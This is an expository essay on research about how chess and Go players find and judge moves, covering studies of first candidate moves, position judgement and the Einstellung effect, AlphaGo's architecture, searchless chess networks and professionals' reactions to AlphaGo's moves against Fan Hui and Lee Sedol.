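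Van Harreveld and colleagues examined how well differences in skill predicted the results of games, using online games played at various speeds by players of various strengths, and games from world championship matches. In both sets, skill predicted results less well when players had less time. They concluded that slow processes matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones. Players short of time also make careless slips, which add luck to the results and may explain part of the effect. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the stronger player's advantage lies almost entirely in what comes to mind immediately.

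Speed tests also don't separate finding a move from judging it. A blitz player has to do both within the same few seconds, so a good result shows that she can do both quickly. Finding and judging can each be fast or slow. Euwe's verdict on the attacked black king came from a brief glance followed by half a minute's thought, and players often discover a new candidate move only after several minutes.

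### The first move considered

A more direct method is to record the first move that occurs to a player and score its quality. Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) did this in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, using grandmasters' ratings to score the moves. They found that players tend to think of better moves first, rather than producing candidates in random order and then sorting them.

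In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (2012), Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues compared the first move that players mentioned with the move they chose after up to five minutes. Stronger players' first ideas were already better, but according to Chassy and colleagues, the quality of the first move accounted for only 7.8% of the variance in skill (a correlation of about .28), against 15.2% for the final choice (about .39). Both skill groups that Moxley and colleagues tested, including one with an average rating of 2194, improved on their first idea by thinking longer.

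Low correlations are expected here because a few moves are a noisy measure of a player's strength. Still, skill showed more clearly in the final choice than in the first idea. The stronger players were better at whatever they did in between, whether that was finding new moves or judging the ones they had. Chassy and colleagues also doubt that the first move mentioned was a quick intuition, because players thinking aloud often spend a couple of minutes getting familiar with the position before they name a move.

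In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy and colleagues (2022) gave 34 chess players four positions each. For each position, players had 15 seconds to write down a move, another 45 seconds to list other candidates, and then four minutes to make a final choice. Two grandmasters, with Stockfish's help, scored the moves from 1 for a losing blunder to 5 for the best move. The first moves averaged 3.05 and the final choices 3.36.

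The ten masters, whose ratings averaged 2506, did as well in 15 seconds as after four minutes. Their first candidate move was better than their second and third. The two weaker groups, with average ratings of 2227 and 1659, gained from extra time, and Medvegy and colleagues found no reliable order in the quality of these players' candidates. These results fit the recognition account well, but the sample was small. The test of whether masters gain less from extra time than the others gave p = .07, so that difference could be due to chance.

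Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with the same four positions and 92 players, most of them weaker than those in the original study. These players listed about two candidates per position and kept their first move as the final choice in 37.3% of cases. Their later candidates weren't significantly worse than their first. Perhaps only strong players tend to think of the best move first, but the players in this study took part at home on their own computers, where they were harder to supervise than in a room.

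In Raab and colleagues' study, players chose better moves when they had more time. Their average rose from 2.32 points after 15 seconds to 2.93 after the extra time, and the share of choices that matched the best move rose from 7% to only 13%. The improvement is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that fast choices were no worse than deliberate ones.

### Moves that someone else proposes

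The reason for those failures is unknown. Some players presumably never thought of the best move, while others may have thought of it and preferred a worse one. The candidate lists could in principle separate the two groups, because a player who wrote the best move down and then chose another made an error of judgement. If she never wrote it down, her list is evidence about how she generates moves, but not about how she would have judged the best move if somebody had shown it to her.

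In all the experiments that scored players' moves, the players (De Groot's grandmasters, Kasparov and the blitz players) chose from moves they had thought of themselves. Their choices are therefore good evidence that strong players think of better moves, and do so early, but the experiments tested their judgement only on this selected list. A player tends to think of moves that look promising to her, so her candidates will include few of the strong moves that she would find strange.

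A player could find a coach's strange move harder to judge than her own candidates because, according to the recognition account, she knows no pattern that would explain the move's purpose. She could also find it easier, because she has only one comparison to make and can spend the whole four minutes on it. The first-move studies don't show which effect is larger. Tests in which players evaluate whole positions, such as Holding's of 1979, don't answer the question by themselves either, because a player may see correctly that White is better without seeing which of two moves keeps the advantage.

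A small change to the first-move experiments would test whether players can recognise a best move they did not find. After the four minutes, the experimenter could show each player who had not listed the best move that move beside the one she had chosen, and ask which was better. The experimenter would sometimes have to show a worse move instead, so that the player could not assume the new move was always better.

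## Experiments on how players judge positions and moves

Experimenters can test judgement without asking for a move by showing players a position and asking who stands better. In 1979 Dennis Holding asked players rated between about 1000 and 2000 to score positions numerically. The stronger players' scores distinguished the positions more sharply and were closer to the actual advantage. According to Chassy and colleagues, however, Holding gave his players three minutes, which is long enough to look ahead. The stronger players could therefore have judged better because they found better moves for both sides, rather than because they had a better sense of the position itself.

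### Judging a position in five seconds

Chassy and colleagues showed 63 strong players 56 positions from recent professional games for five seconds each, which left almost no time for look-ahead. The players chose one of seven verdicts, from a decisive advantage for Black, through equality, to a decisive advantage for White. The chess program Fritz 12 supplied the correct answers, and each verdict was correct for eight positions. A player who called a position equal when White had a clear advantage was wrong by two steps on this scale.

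| Group | Average rating | Average error in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate masters | 2106 | 1.58 |
| Masters | 2314 | 1.52 |
| International players | 2486 | 1.39 |
| World-class players | 2691 | 1.17 |

The stronger players judged better and took no longer to answer. Differences in rating accounted for 44% of the variance in error, a correlation of about .66. The figure for the moves players chose in the 2012 experiment on first ideas and final choices was far lower, at 15.2%. But Chassy and colleagues used more positions and a wider range of skill, and both tend to raise a correlation. In an earlier experiment by Gobet, the figure for the quality of the chosen move was 29.2%. So it isn't clear that players differ more in judging positions than in choosing moves.

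The errors are surprisingly large. Someone who answered "equal" every time, without looking at the board, would have been out by an average of 12/7, or 1.71 steps. The candidate masters did only about 8% better than that. Chassy and colleagues fitted a line to the results:

error = 3.148 − 0.000721 × rating

At a rating of 2000, the bottom of the players' range, the line gives an average error of 1.71 steps, the same as answering "equal" every time. Someone who knew only which side was ahead, if either, and called every advantage small would have an average error of 0.86, which is better than even the world-class players did.

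Candidate masters may still be able to tell good positions from bad ones. A player could rank all 56 positions correctly and still be a step or two out on many of them, because she reserves "decisive" for more lopsided positions than the program does. The errors were indeed largest in the most one-sided positions. Chassy and colleagues suggest that experts know less about such positions because they seldom meet them. The scale may also explain part of the pattern, since a random guess is out by an average of three steps when the correct answer is at one end and by only 1.7 when it is in the middle.

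When a player chooses a move, only the order in which she ranks the resulting positions matters. She will still pick the best move if she judges every advantage to be half its true size, but she may pick the worse of two moves if small errors lead her to rank their positions in the wrong order. A seven-step scale also provides little information about close choices, because the positions after two good moves would usually get the same verdict.

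Choosing a move also differs from these tests because a player comparing two moves has to judge positions that are not on the board yet. In 1985, Holding and Pfau found that stronger players are also better at judging positions they have to imagine. A weaker player is therefore at a disadvantage even if she looks ahead along the same line as a master, because she judges the final position less accurately.

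### Finding the reply that refutes a move

In *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing*, Cowley and Byrne (2004) examined how players test a move they are considering. The researchers treated the move as a hypothesis ("this is good for me") and an opponent's strong reply as evidence that could prove it false. Psychologists have often found that people look for evidence that supports their hypotheses and neglect evidence against them. Cowley and Byrne expected chess masters to be better than weaker players at finding the damaging replies.

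Cowley and Byrne recruited 20 members of the Irish Chess Union and mainly compared five masters, including one grandmaster, with five weaker players. They called the weaker players novices, but these were experienced players, drawn from a group with an average rating of 1509. Each player had three minutes to choose a move in an unfamiliar middlegame position while thinking aloud. The positions were level, with no obvious win or loss. Afterwards the experimenter read back every line the player had mentioned and asked whether it had turned out well, badly or neutrally. Cowley and Byrne then had the program Fritz 8 score the position at the end of each line.

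The ten players produced 218 lines on three normal positions. Masters averaged about eight lines each per position, and the weaker players about six. Only half of the lines were complete enough to score, and the table gives the averages per player for those lines.

| Player's verdict on the end of the line | Masters | Weaker players |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the program's | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Too optimistic | 3.4 | 5.0 |
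| Too pessimistic | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The masters judged 56% of their lines correctly, and the weaker players 28% of theirs. A random guess among the three possible verdicts would be right a third of the time, so the weaker players did no better than chance, even though they had followed these lines move by move. Their wrong verdicts were usually too optimistic.

The masters also correctly judged more lines to end badly for themselves, 3.2 per player against 1.2 for the weaker players. Cowley and Byrne report p = .039 for this difference using a one-tailed test; a two-tailed test would give about .08. Weaker players more often thought a line had ended well when it had ended badly (2.6 times against 1.6), but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .094, also one-tailed). Ten players are too few to settle either point. *Chess masters’ hypothesis testing in games of dynamic equilibrium*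 (Cowley, 2016) analysed 57 thinking-aloud records, but these again came from five masters and five weaker players.

Cowley and Byrne conclude that the weaker players tended to imagine the opponent playing moves that fitted the player's own plans. The scores are poor evidence for this, because the program didn't score the imagined replies. If a player imagines a helpful reply, the line may really end well for her, and both she and the program will rate it as good, even though she was wrong about the reply. The lines that Cowley and Byrne had to leave out might be more informative. In a quarter of all lines, the player skipped an essential move, and in one example a master pushed a pawn and then captured with another pawn without mentioning any move by the opponent in between.

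The players also gave their verdicts after choosing a move, so some may have exaggerated the merits of the lines that supported their choice. The moves are stronger evidence. Fritz 8 rated the masters 0.31 pawns ahead on average after their chosen moves and the weaker players 1.2 pawns behind, in positions that had been level.

### Why judging a move requires finding others

The club player who considered taking a pawn with her queen rejected the idea only because she saw Black's knight move three plies later. If she had missed that move, she would have thought she was a pawn ahead, even though she would have known just as well what the pieces are worth. She had to find Black's move before she could use that knowledge to judge the capture correctly.

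When a player looks for a refutation of a move and finds none, the move is more likely to be sound, but how much more likely depends on how good she is at finding refutations. Suppose half of the moves she is tempted to play have a refutation, and she finds 40% of these refutations. If she finds nothing wrong with a move, the chance that it is sound rises only from 50% to about 63%. For a master who finds 90% of refutations, it rises to about 91%. The two players may feel equally sure, since each has looked and found nothing.

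A player overrates a line when she misses a move for her opponent and underrates it when she misses one of her own. When a coach shows the club player the quiet knight retreat, both mistakes lead her to prefer the move she wanted to play. If the retreat works only because of three accurate follow-up moves, and she finds each of them 80% of the time, she will see the point of it about half the time (0.8³ is 0.51). Otherwise she will probably think it wastes a move. She may also be overrating her own move because she has missed Black's best answer to it.

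### When a familiar idea hides a better one

Strong players can also miss moves because of what they know. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, gave expert players a position with two ways to force checkmate and asked for the shorter one. The longer way took five moves and ended in a smothered mate, in which a knight attacks a king hemmed in by its own pieces. Good players all know this pattern, and everyone in the experiment quickly noticed that it might work. After that, they seemed unable to see the faster mate.

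When the experimenters moved one bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, players did find the faster mate, according to Scientific American's *How Psychologists Study the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (2014). The faster mate was therefore not too hard for them, and the familiar idea had kept them from seeing it. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. It occurs in many kinds of problem solving, according to Sheridan and Reingold's *The mechanisms and boundary conditions of the Einstellung effect in chess* (2013).

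Records of players' eye movements suggest how the blocking works. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, report that a player's first idea draws attention to the parts of the problem that fit it and away from those that don't. This continues even while players believe they are looking for alternatives, so a player may sincerely say she has searched the whole board when her eyes have hardly left the squares that matter for her first idea.

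The experts failed mainly at finding moves, but this also led to a wrong judgement, because they couldn't correctly decide whether the smothered mate was the shortest available without thinking of the shorter one. Any judgement that a move is "best" has this weakness, since it depends on how the move compares with all the others, including those the player hasn't considered. The experts were right that the smothered mate wins, and in an ordinary game that would have been all they needed to know.

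The effect may do more harm when the first idea is unsound. If a player keeps looking at the squares where a plan succeeds, they may overlook a refutation that begins on the other side of the board. This could have contributed to the weaker players' optimism in Cowley and Byrne's experiment, though the experiment didn't include eye tracking.

An expert who is shown the shorter mate can easily check it, so pointing it out solves most of the problem. A quiet move is harder to check, and the player's first idea may keep distracting her while she tries.

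### Knowing what kind of move to play

In the experiments so far, failing to find moves led to poor judgement. But evidence from shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, suggests that players can correctly judge what a position requires when they can't pick the move. Neuroscientists showed shogi players a position and asked them to decide within seconds whether to attack or defend. In a separate task, the players had to choose a specific move.

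The clearest comparison comes from a version of the experiment run outside the brain scanner, in which both tasks offered only two choices. The neuroscientists analysed the answers of six experienced amateurs ranked 3 or 4 dan. These players chose correctly between attack and defence 68% of the time, but chose the better of two moves only 48% of the time, no better than chance. They also took slightly longer to choose moves, 4.4 seconds against 4.0.

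In the scanner, activity in one part of the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the brain, rose and fell with the value of attacking, and activity in another part rose and fell with the value of defending. Several other regions were active while players chose concrete moves, but their activity didn't follow these values when players chose between attack and defence. The players therefore don't seem to have chosen a plan by first finding the best attacking move and the best defensive move and then comparing them.

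Even so, their choice of plan was related to the moves available. The neuroscientists used a shogi program to score the moves and found that they could best predict a player's choice from two averages, the value of the three best attacking moves and that of the three best defensive ones. Perhaps players respond to features that make many attacking moves good at once, such as an exposed king. Such features would help little in choosing between two attacking moves, because both benefit from them.

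The 2026 repetition of the first-move experiment found a similar result for chess, although Raab and colleagues collected the data for another purpose. Two grandmasters had classed two of the four positions as tactical, calling for concrete threats and immediate gains, and the other two as strategic, with more room for long-term plans. Nobody told the players which were which. After choosing a move, they rated its purpose on scales from −4 to 4. On the scale from tactical to strategic, their ratings averaged −1.23 in the tactical positions and 0.97 in the strategic ones. They made a similar distinction between short-term and long-term aims.

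These players had seldom found the best move, and in one position they proposed 19 different moves as best. Yet on average they recognised what kind of position they were in. The result is suggestive at most, since the players were describing their own moves and saw only four positions. The order was also always the same, with the tactical positions first.

If the finding holds up, it suggests one way a weaker player could partly recognise a strong move. In a position where she would want to attack, she might see that an attacking move fits and reject a passive one. This would help her against a bad adviser who proposes the wrong kind of move, but not in choosing between two advisers who both want to attack.

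### Judging moves that other people found

*A psychometric analysis of chess expertise* (van der Maas and Wagenmakers, 2005) introduced the Amsterdam Chess Test, a standard psychological test that also measures several chess abilities separately. In its five parts, players choose moves, predict moves, recall positions, answer questions about chess knowledge and fill in a questionnaire on motivation. The test is very reliable and predicts ratings well. Taking account of response speed improves it further, especially on easy items, where most players answer correctly and differ mainly in speed.

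Choosing and predicting are different tasks, since a player may predict a move that she would not play herself, but both require her to come up with a move. None of the five parts tests how well she can grade a move that somebody else proposes, so her results can't show whether she judges better than she plays.

The other experiments leave the same gap. Holding asked players about positions, as did Chassy and colleagues, and Cowley and Byrne asked about lines the players had thought of themselves. The shogi players did choose between moves they were given, and their 48% is a reason not to assume that choosing between two moves is easy. But they were strong amateurs working in seconds, so we can infer little from their result about what a club player could do in four minutes. Experiments that ask weaker players to judge a stronger player's move seem to be rare.

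These experiments would not be hard to run. A player who can pick the better of two moves 64% of the time would need to judge about 50 pairs for her score to be two standard errors above chance. At four minutes a pair, that would take her more than three hours, but a group could judge that many pairs much faster. In Raab and colleagues' study, players missed the best move in about 320 of their final choices. Having players compare each of those choices with the best move would have provided enough data to distinguish a success rate of 56% from guessing, at least for the four positions in the study.

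## Playing programs: separate parts for proposing and judging

Programmers can test a program with the part that proposes moves switched off, but nobody can test a human player's judgement this way. AlphaGo had one neural network for proposing moves and another for judging positions, and its developers measured how well it played with each one removed.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

The policy network proposed moves. Silver and colleagues trained it to predict what humans would play, using 160,000 games by players ranked 6 to 9 dan on KGS. On positions held back from training, the most accurate version picked the human's move 57% of the time.

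AlphaGo judged positions in two ways. One was the playout, in which a small, fast program chose moves for both sides until the game ended, and AlphaGo used the result to evaluate the original position. This program predicted only 24% of the experts' moves, but it took two microseconds to choose a move, while the policy network took three milliseconds.

The other judge was the value network. Silver and colleagues first let a copy of the policy network improve by playing against earlier versions of itself. The improved copy then played 30 million games, and the value network learned to predict the winner of each game from one position in it. One of its estimates was almost as accurate as averaging playouts by the improved copy, and took 15,000 times less computing.

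Tree search combined these parts by repeating one step thousands of times. Each step starts from the position on the board and follows moves that the search has already explored. At every turn, it takes the move *a* with the highest total of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average evaluation of the move so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. P(a) is the probability the policy network assigns to the move, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The constant c was 5 in AlphaGo. The second term is a bonus for moves that have a high P(a) and that the search has seldom tried.

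Suppose there are three moves and the search has made 100 tries, so √N is 10.

| Move | P | n | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.28 | 25 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| C | 0.02 | 5 | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The search tries B, picks the opponent's reply by the same rule from the opponent's point of view, and continues until it reaches a new position. Suppose the value network gives this position 0.40 and a playout from it ends in a loss, −1. AlphaGo weighted the two equally, so the combined score is −0.30. The search adds this score to the record of every move on the path. B's average becomes (25 × 0.20 − 0.30)/26, or 0.18, and its total drops to 0.70, which is still the highest, so the search tries B again.

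When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often, because a few outlying evaluations affect that count less than they affect the move's average evaluation. In this example it would still play A, and B would need many more tries to overtake A.

The formula also determines how long the search takes to try a move that the policy network rates as unlikely. If the network gives a move a probability of one in a thousand, the bonus for trying it the first time reaches 0.5 after 10,000 tries of other moves. At one in ten thousand, that takes a million. The value network can't help with a move that the search hasn't reached, however good the network is.

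### What each part was worth

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with different parts removed. Every version had five seconds per move on the same machine. The versions without the policy network proposed moves with a much simpler method based on small patterns of stones.

| What proposed moves | What judged positions | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Value network and playouts | 2890 |
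| Policy network | Playouts | 2416 |
| Policy network | Value network | 2177 |
| Simple patterns | Value network and playouts | 2077 |
| Simple patterns | Value network | 1655 |
| Policy network | Nothing (no search) | 1517 |
| Simple patterns | Playouts | 1457 |

Adding the policy network raised the rating by 813 points in the version with both judges, 959 in the version with only playouts, and 522 in the version with only the value network. Replacing playouts with the value network lowered the rating when the policy network proposed moves, but raised it when the simple patterns did. A part's contribution therefore depends on what the other parts can do. The two judges worked better together than either did alone, presumably because they made different mistakes.

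The policy network alone played at a decent amateur level. Its rating of 1,517 was about 200 points above Pachi's, a program that had reached 2 dan on KGS. Adding search and both methods of judging positions raised the rating by another 1,373 points. The tournament results can't show how much of that gain came from judging and how much from looking ahead, because the search needs some way to judge the positions it reaches.

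The version with both judges and the simple patterns was rated 560 points above the policy network alone, so it should have won about 96% of their games. But it won only 52%, give or take about 16 percentage points. Its higher rating came from better results against other programs.

The paper also reports that the improved copy of the policy network beat the original in more than 80% of their games, yet AlphaGo as a whole was stronger with the original proposing moves. Silver and colleagues suggest that the original, trained on human games, offered a varied set of promising moves, while the improved copy concentrated on a single best one. Variety may be more useful than a good first choice when something else judges the candidates.

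Speed matters too. One policy network was more accurate than the standard one but took nearly twelve times as long per position. It won 69% of games against the standard network when both played without search, but 5% when used inside AlphaGo's search.

These figures do not measure how much finding and judging contribute to a human's strength. The search uses the policy network to choose moves for both sides throughout its look-ahead, so removing the network makes the judging worse too. The club player who overlooks Black's knight move has the same trouble judging her queen's capture. The value network also depended on a policy network, whose games it learned from. Every version could also examine far more positions in five seconds than a person could in an hour, which may make up for a weak proposer in a way that no human can copy.

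### Strong play without look-ahead

Networks can now play good chess with almost no search, which allows a simpler comparison between proposing and judging. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had Stockfish 16 score the positions and moves from 10 million human games, then trained networks on three tasks. One network predicted Stockfish's preferred move. Another predicted the value of a position, and chose a move by evaluating the position that each legal move led to. The third predicted the value of each legal move directly.

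| What the network predicted | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| Best move | 65.7% | 56.7% |
| Value of a position | 77.5% | 58.5% |
| Value of a move | 83.3% | 63.0% |

Judging moves worked better than proposing them, but the networks had not been trained on the same amount of data. The full dataset contains 15.3 billion move values but only about 530 million positions. When Ruoss and colleagues trained all three networks on equal amounts, the results largely confirmed that the extra data explained the lead of the network trained on move values. The network that predicted best moves was also at a disadvantage because its training data didn't include how good the other moves were.

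A fairer test uses one program whose network both proposes moves and judges positions. Leela Chess Zero and AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that learned chess through self-play, can each play the move their policy output ranks first, or judge the position after every legal move and choose the best. Ruoss and colleagues rated both methods. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, did the same for a newer Leela network in a tournament tied to the same rating scale.

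| Network | Plays its first choice | Judges every legal move | Searches (400 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela, older network | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela, Chessformer network | 2374 | 2466 | not tested |

Each network played better when it judged every move and chose the one it rated highest than when it proposed a move directly. Judging every move is Shannon's method, and it works here despite the many candidates, presumably because the networks' errors are small and largely cancel between similar positions.

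The advantage is modest, however. For the Chessformer network it is 92 points, an expected score of 0.63, and it takes about 20 times as much computation because the network has to run once for every legal move. Judging the position after each move also means looking one ply ahead, which gives this method a little help that the other lacks.

Even a network's first choices can beat good human players. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that a Leela network playing its first choices won all five games against a human rated above 2100. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network reached a rating of 2895 in blitz games against humans on the website Lichess, which they call grandmaster level.

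Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the word "grandmaster" goes too far. The network rated 2895 against humans was rated only 2299 in a tournament of engines, online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested such a network in slow games. Their caution seems right, although a program winning all five games against an expert without calculating would have been remarkable a few years ago.

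Miłosz and colleagues also found that when a Leela network missed the solution to a puzzle, the solution was its second choice 71% of the time. A judge who only had to compare the network's top two moves could therefore have corrected most of the failures. Further training by self-play raised the share of solved puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9%, but it recovered no solution to which the original network had given a probability below about 5%.

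Puzzle results are an imperfect measure of playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a version on puzzles alone, it made the largest gains at puzzles but lost roughly 260 rating points in games. Every puzzle has a winning move, but most game positions do not, so a player who always expects one may take unsound risks.

Look-ahead search still adds a great deal of strength. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that rates 1,658 with its policy network alone and 3,251 with 100,000 search steps per move, though the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. The strongest engines all search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, from a list that rates engines against each other. Monroe and colleagues report that Leela has nevertheless won several tournaments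 ahead of Stockfish since adopting the Chessformer network.

### Learning from weaker players

AlphaGo's policy network learned from strong amateurs and then needed search or self-play to surpass them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a network can outplay the people it learned from without search or self-play. The researchers trained chess models to predict the next move in Lichess games, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received no ratings and no engine scores. The models limited to 1000 and 1300 reached a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training games.

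They managed this only when the researchers changed how the models chose moves. A model that imitates players faithfully draws its move at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can't do better on average than the best player if every player is equally likely to supply each example. But lowering a setting called temperature shifts probability towards the most likely moves. At a temperature near zero, the model almost always plays the move with the highest probability.

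Suppose that in some position 40% of players choose the best move, and the other 60% divide equally among six bad ones. A model that imitates these players exactly plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares each probability and rescales, which raises the best move's share to 73% (0.16 out of 0.22). At a temperature near zero, it plays the best move every time, even though most of the players chose a bad one. The best move wins because the players' errors are spread over different moves, as in a vote by a crowd.

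If instead 45% of the players fall for the same tempting capture, the method makes things worse, because a model at low temperature will then always play that capture. Averaging removes only the mistakes that differ from player to player.

The measurements fit the explanation that weak players mostly play reasonable moves and each blunders at different moments. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly 0 raised agreement with Stockfish's best move from 22.6% to 29.6%. The change improved the chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions.

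The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found that these players' moves were less varied in common positions. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Players rated 1500 may lack knowledge that averaging their moves can't supply. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers could measure variety only in positions that occur in many games, which leaves out most middlegames.

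A follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tested the mechanism outside chess, using simulated experts who each knew a random part of a body of invented facts. A model trained on statements from 100 experts who were right about only 20% of the facts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. The experts' errors were independent by design. Abreu and colleagues note that real people often share misconceptions, and that a model then has to learn more from those who know the subject.

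Models trained on human moves have also become stronger. *CHSM8* (2026) presents a model rated 1837 that likewise learned only by predicting moves and uses no search. It won 163 games against Zhang and colleagues' 1500 model, drew 30 and lost 7. Its developers had expected a large gap because the older model had learned only from weaker players. Averaging made the earlier models stronger than the players they learned from, but their strength still depended on who those players were.

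OpenAI's weak-to-strong study (2023), whose tasks included chess puzzles, trained a stronger language model on the answers of a weaker one, including its mistakes. The stronger model can do more than average out errors, because it may already have knowledge that the weaker model lacks, and training may only need to draw it out.

A chess network can represent information that its moves don't reflect. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts what a human of a given rating would play. They collected more than a million positions in which it blunders when set to a low rating and finds the best move when set to a high one. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal activity with about 96% accuracy at every rating setting, including the low ones at which it blundered.

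Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns this internal activity into a move. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The training supplied the correct moves, and the researchers had chosen positions that the network could already solve at its highest setting, so the large gain is unsurprising. We also can't infer that a human rated 1100 has similar unused knowledge, because Maia-2 learned from players of many strengths and imitates weak ones only when set to a low rating.

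### A weakness that a human can exploit

More search may not help a program whose value network misjudges a whole class of positions.

KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human, has a weakness of this kind. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained another program to beat it. The attacking program leads KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misjudges whether the ring can survive, treating it as safe until it is too late to save. The attack worked even when KataGo used ten million search steps per move.

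One of the researchers, an amateur, learned the attack and won convincingly with it against several superhuman programs, without a computer's help during the games. He could see that the ring was in danger when KataGo's evaluation didn't reflect this. But a program had already found the plan and shown that it won. His success is therefore good evidence that a much weaker player can understand and use a strong plan once shown it, at least when the plan ends in something as concrete as a capture. It doesn't suggest that he could judge KataGo's ordinary moves.

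KataGo's developers tried to fix the fault by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results. A retrained attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version, which used 4,096 search steps per move. The developers added more positions in February 2024, but a new attacker still won 56% against the May version at 65,536 steps. These win rates were lower than against the original program, so the extra training had helped without removing the weakness. The successful attacks used differently shaped groups inside the ring, and the researchers write that a human can easily handle all of them correctly.

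## How professionals judged AlphaGo's moves

The amateur who used the ring attack could check on the board that it worked, because it ended in a capture. The professionals who watched AlphaGo in 2015 and 2016 had a harder task, because many of the moves that puzzled them would help the program, if at all, fifty or a hundred moves later, and at first nobody knew whether it was stronger than they were.

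### The games against Fan Hui

AlphaGo's first professional opponent was Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional. They played two five-game series in London in October 2015. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* says that players had an hour each plus overtime in the morning games and 30 seconds a move in the afternoon games. AlphaGo won all five of the slower, official games. Silver and colleagues report that it won the fast games 3–2.

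DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Fan said that if nobody had told him, he might have taken AlphaGo for a slightly strange but very strong human. Toby Manning, the referee, had expected Fan to win. When he played through the games, he couldn't tell which side was the computer. Older programs would make sensible moves for a while and then go badly wrong, but AlphaGo didn't.

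Stronger players were less impressed. Michael Redmond, an American 9-dan professional, told the American Go E-Journal that AlphaGo's openings against Fan had been too orthodox. He thought its play as Black was too simple to make up for the points White receives as compensation.

DeepMind had meanwhile arranged a five-game match in March against Lee Sedol of South Korea, the winner of 18 world titles. The University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* reports that professionals gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10% chance in each game. Those odds imply a rating about 380 to 510 points below Lee's and less than a 1% chance of winning the match. International Business Times' *Google AI outsmarts human champion of Go board-game with 5-0 score* reports that Lee Sedol predicted he would win 5–0, or 4–1 at worst. But Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation,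 put the chances at 50% each after hearing more about the program.

AlphaGo won the match 4–1, so the professionals' forecasts were badly wrong, but they had seen only the October version. DeepMind later rated that version at 3,144 and the one that played Lee in March at 3,739, which is 595 points higher. If the professionals were right about the October version, the March version should have been about 85 to 215 points stronger than Lee and scored between 62% and 77% against him. It scored 80%. DeepMind's ratings come largely from games between programs and may exaggerate the gain against humans, so the close agreement is partly luck. Still, the professionals may have judged the October games quite well and only failed to predict how fast the program would improve.

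### First surprises in Seoul

After losing the first game on 9 March, Lee said he had never thought he would lose, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player*. Redmond, who commentated for the English-language broadcast, found AlphaGo's play strong but saw nothing original in it. He had expected its 102nd move, which surprised Lee.

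Redmond had foreseen one of AlphaGo's best moves, but he couldn't tell that the program was ahead. About three hours into the game, Google executives in a private room were smiling at AlphaGo's evaluation, which the public couldn't see. Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* reports that the expert commentators remained unsure who was winning until just before Lee resigned, and that Redmond was still calling the game very close towards the end.

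AlphaGo played Black in the second game and soon broke with convention. At move 13 it played elsewhere instead of giving a group of stones at the bottom of the board the usual support. Move 15 was a peep, a move that threatens to cut two opposing stones apart. Kierulf wrote the same day, in *AlphaGo Don't Care* (2016), that professionals usually play this peep much later, and never before supporting the stones at the bottom.

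The Japanese professional O Meien described his colleagues' reaction in a book published in late 2017, which John Fairbairn summarises in the forum discussion *O Meien on AlphaGo*. They enjoyed AlphaGo's first few moves but stopped smiling at the 13th. O called the principles that these moves broke "standard theory".

### Move 37

A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally from an opposing stone, on the side towards the centre. Players use it to press the opponent down towards the edge. The target is normally on the third line, so the shoulder hit lands on the fourth. AlphaGo's 37th move was instead a shoulder hit on the fifth line, against Lee's stone on the fourth line on the right side.

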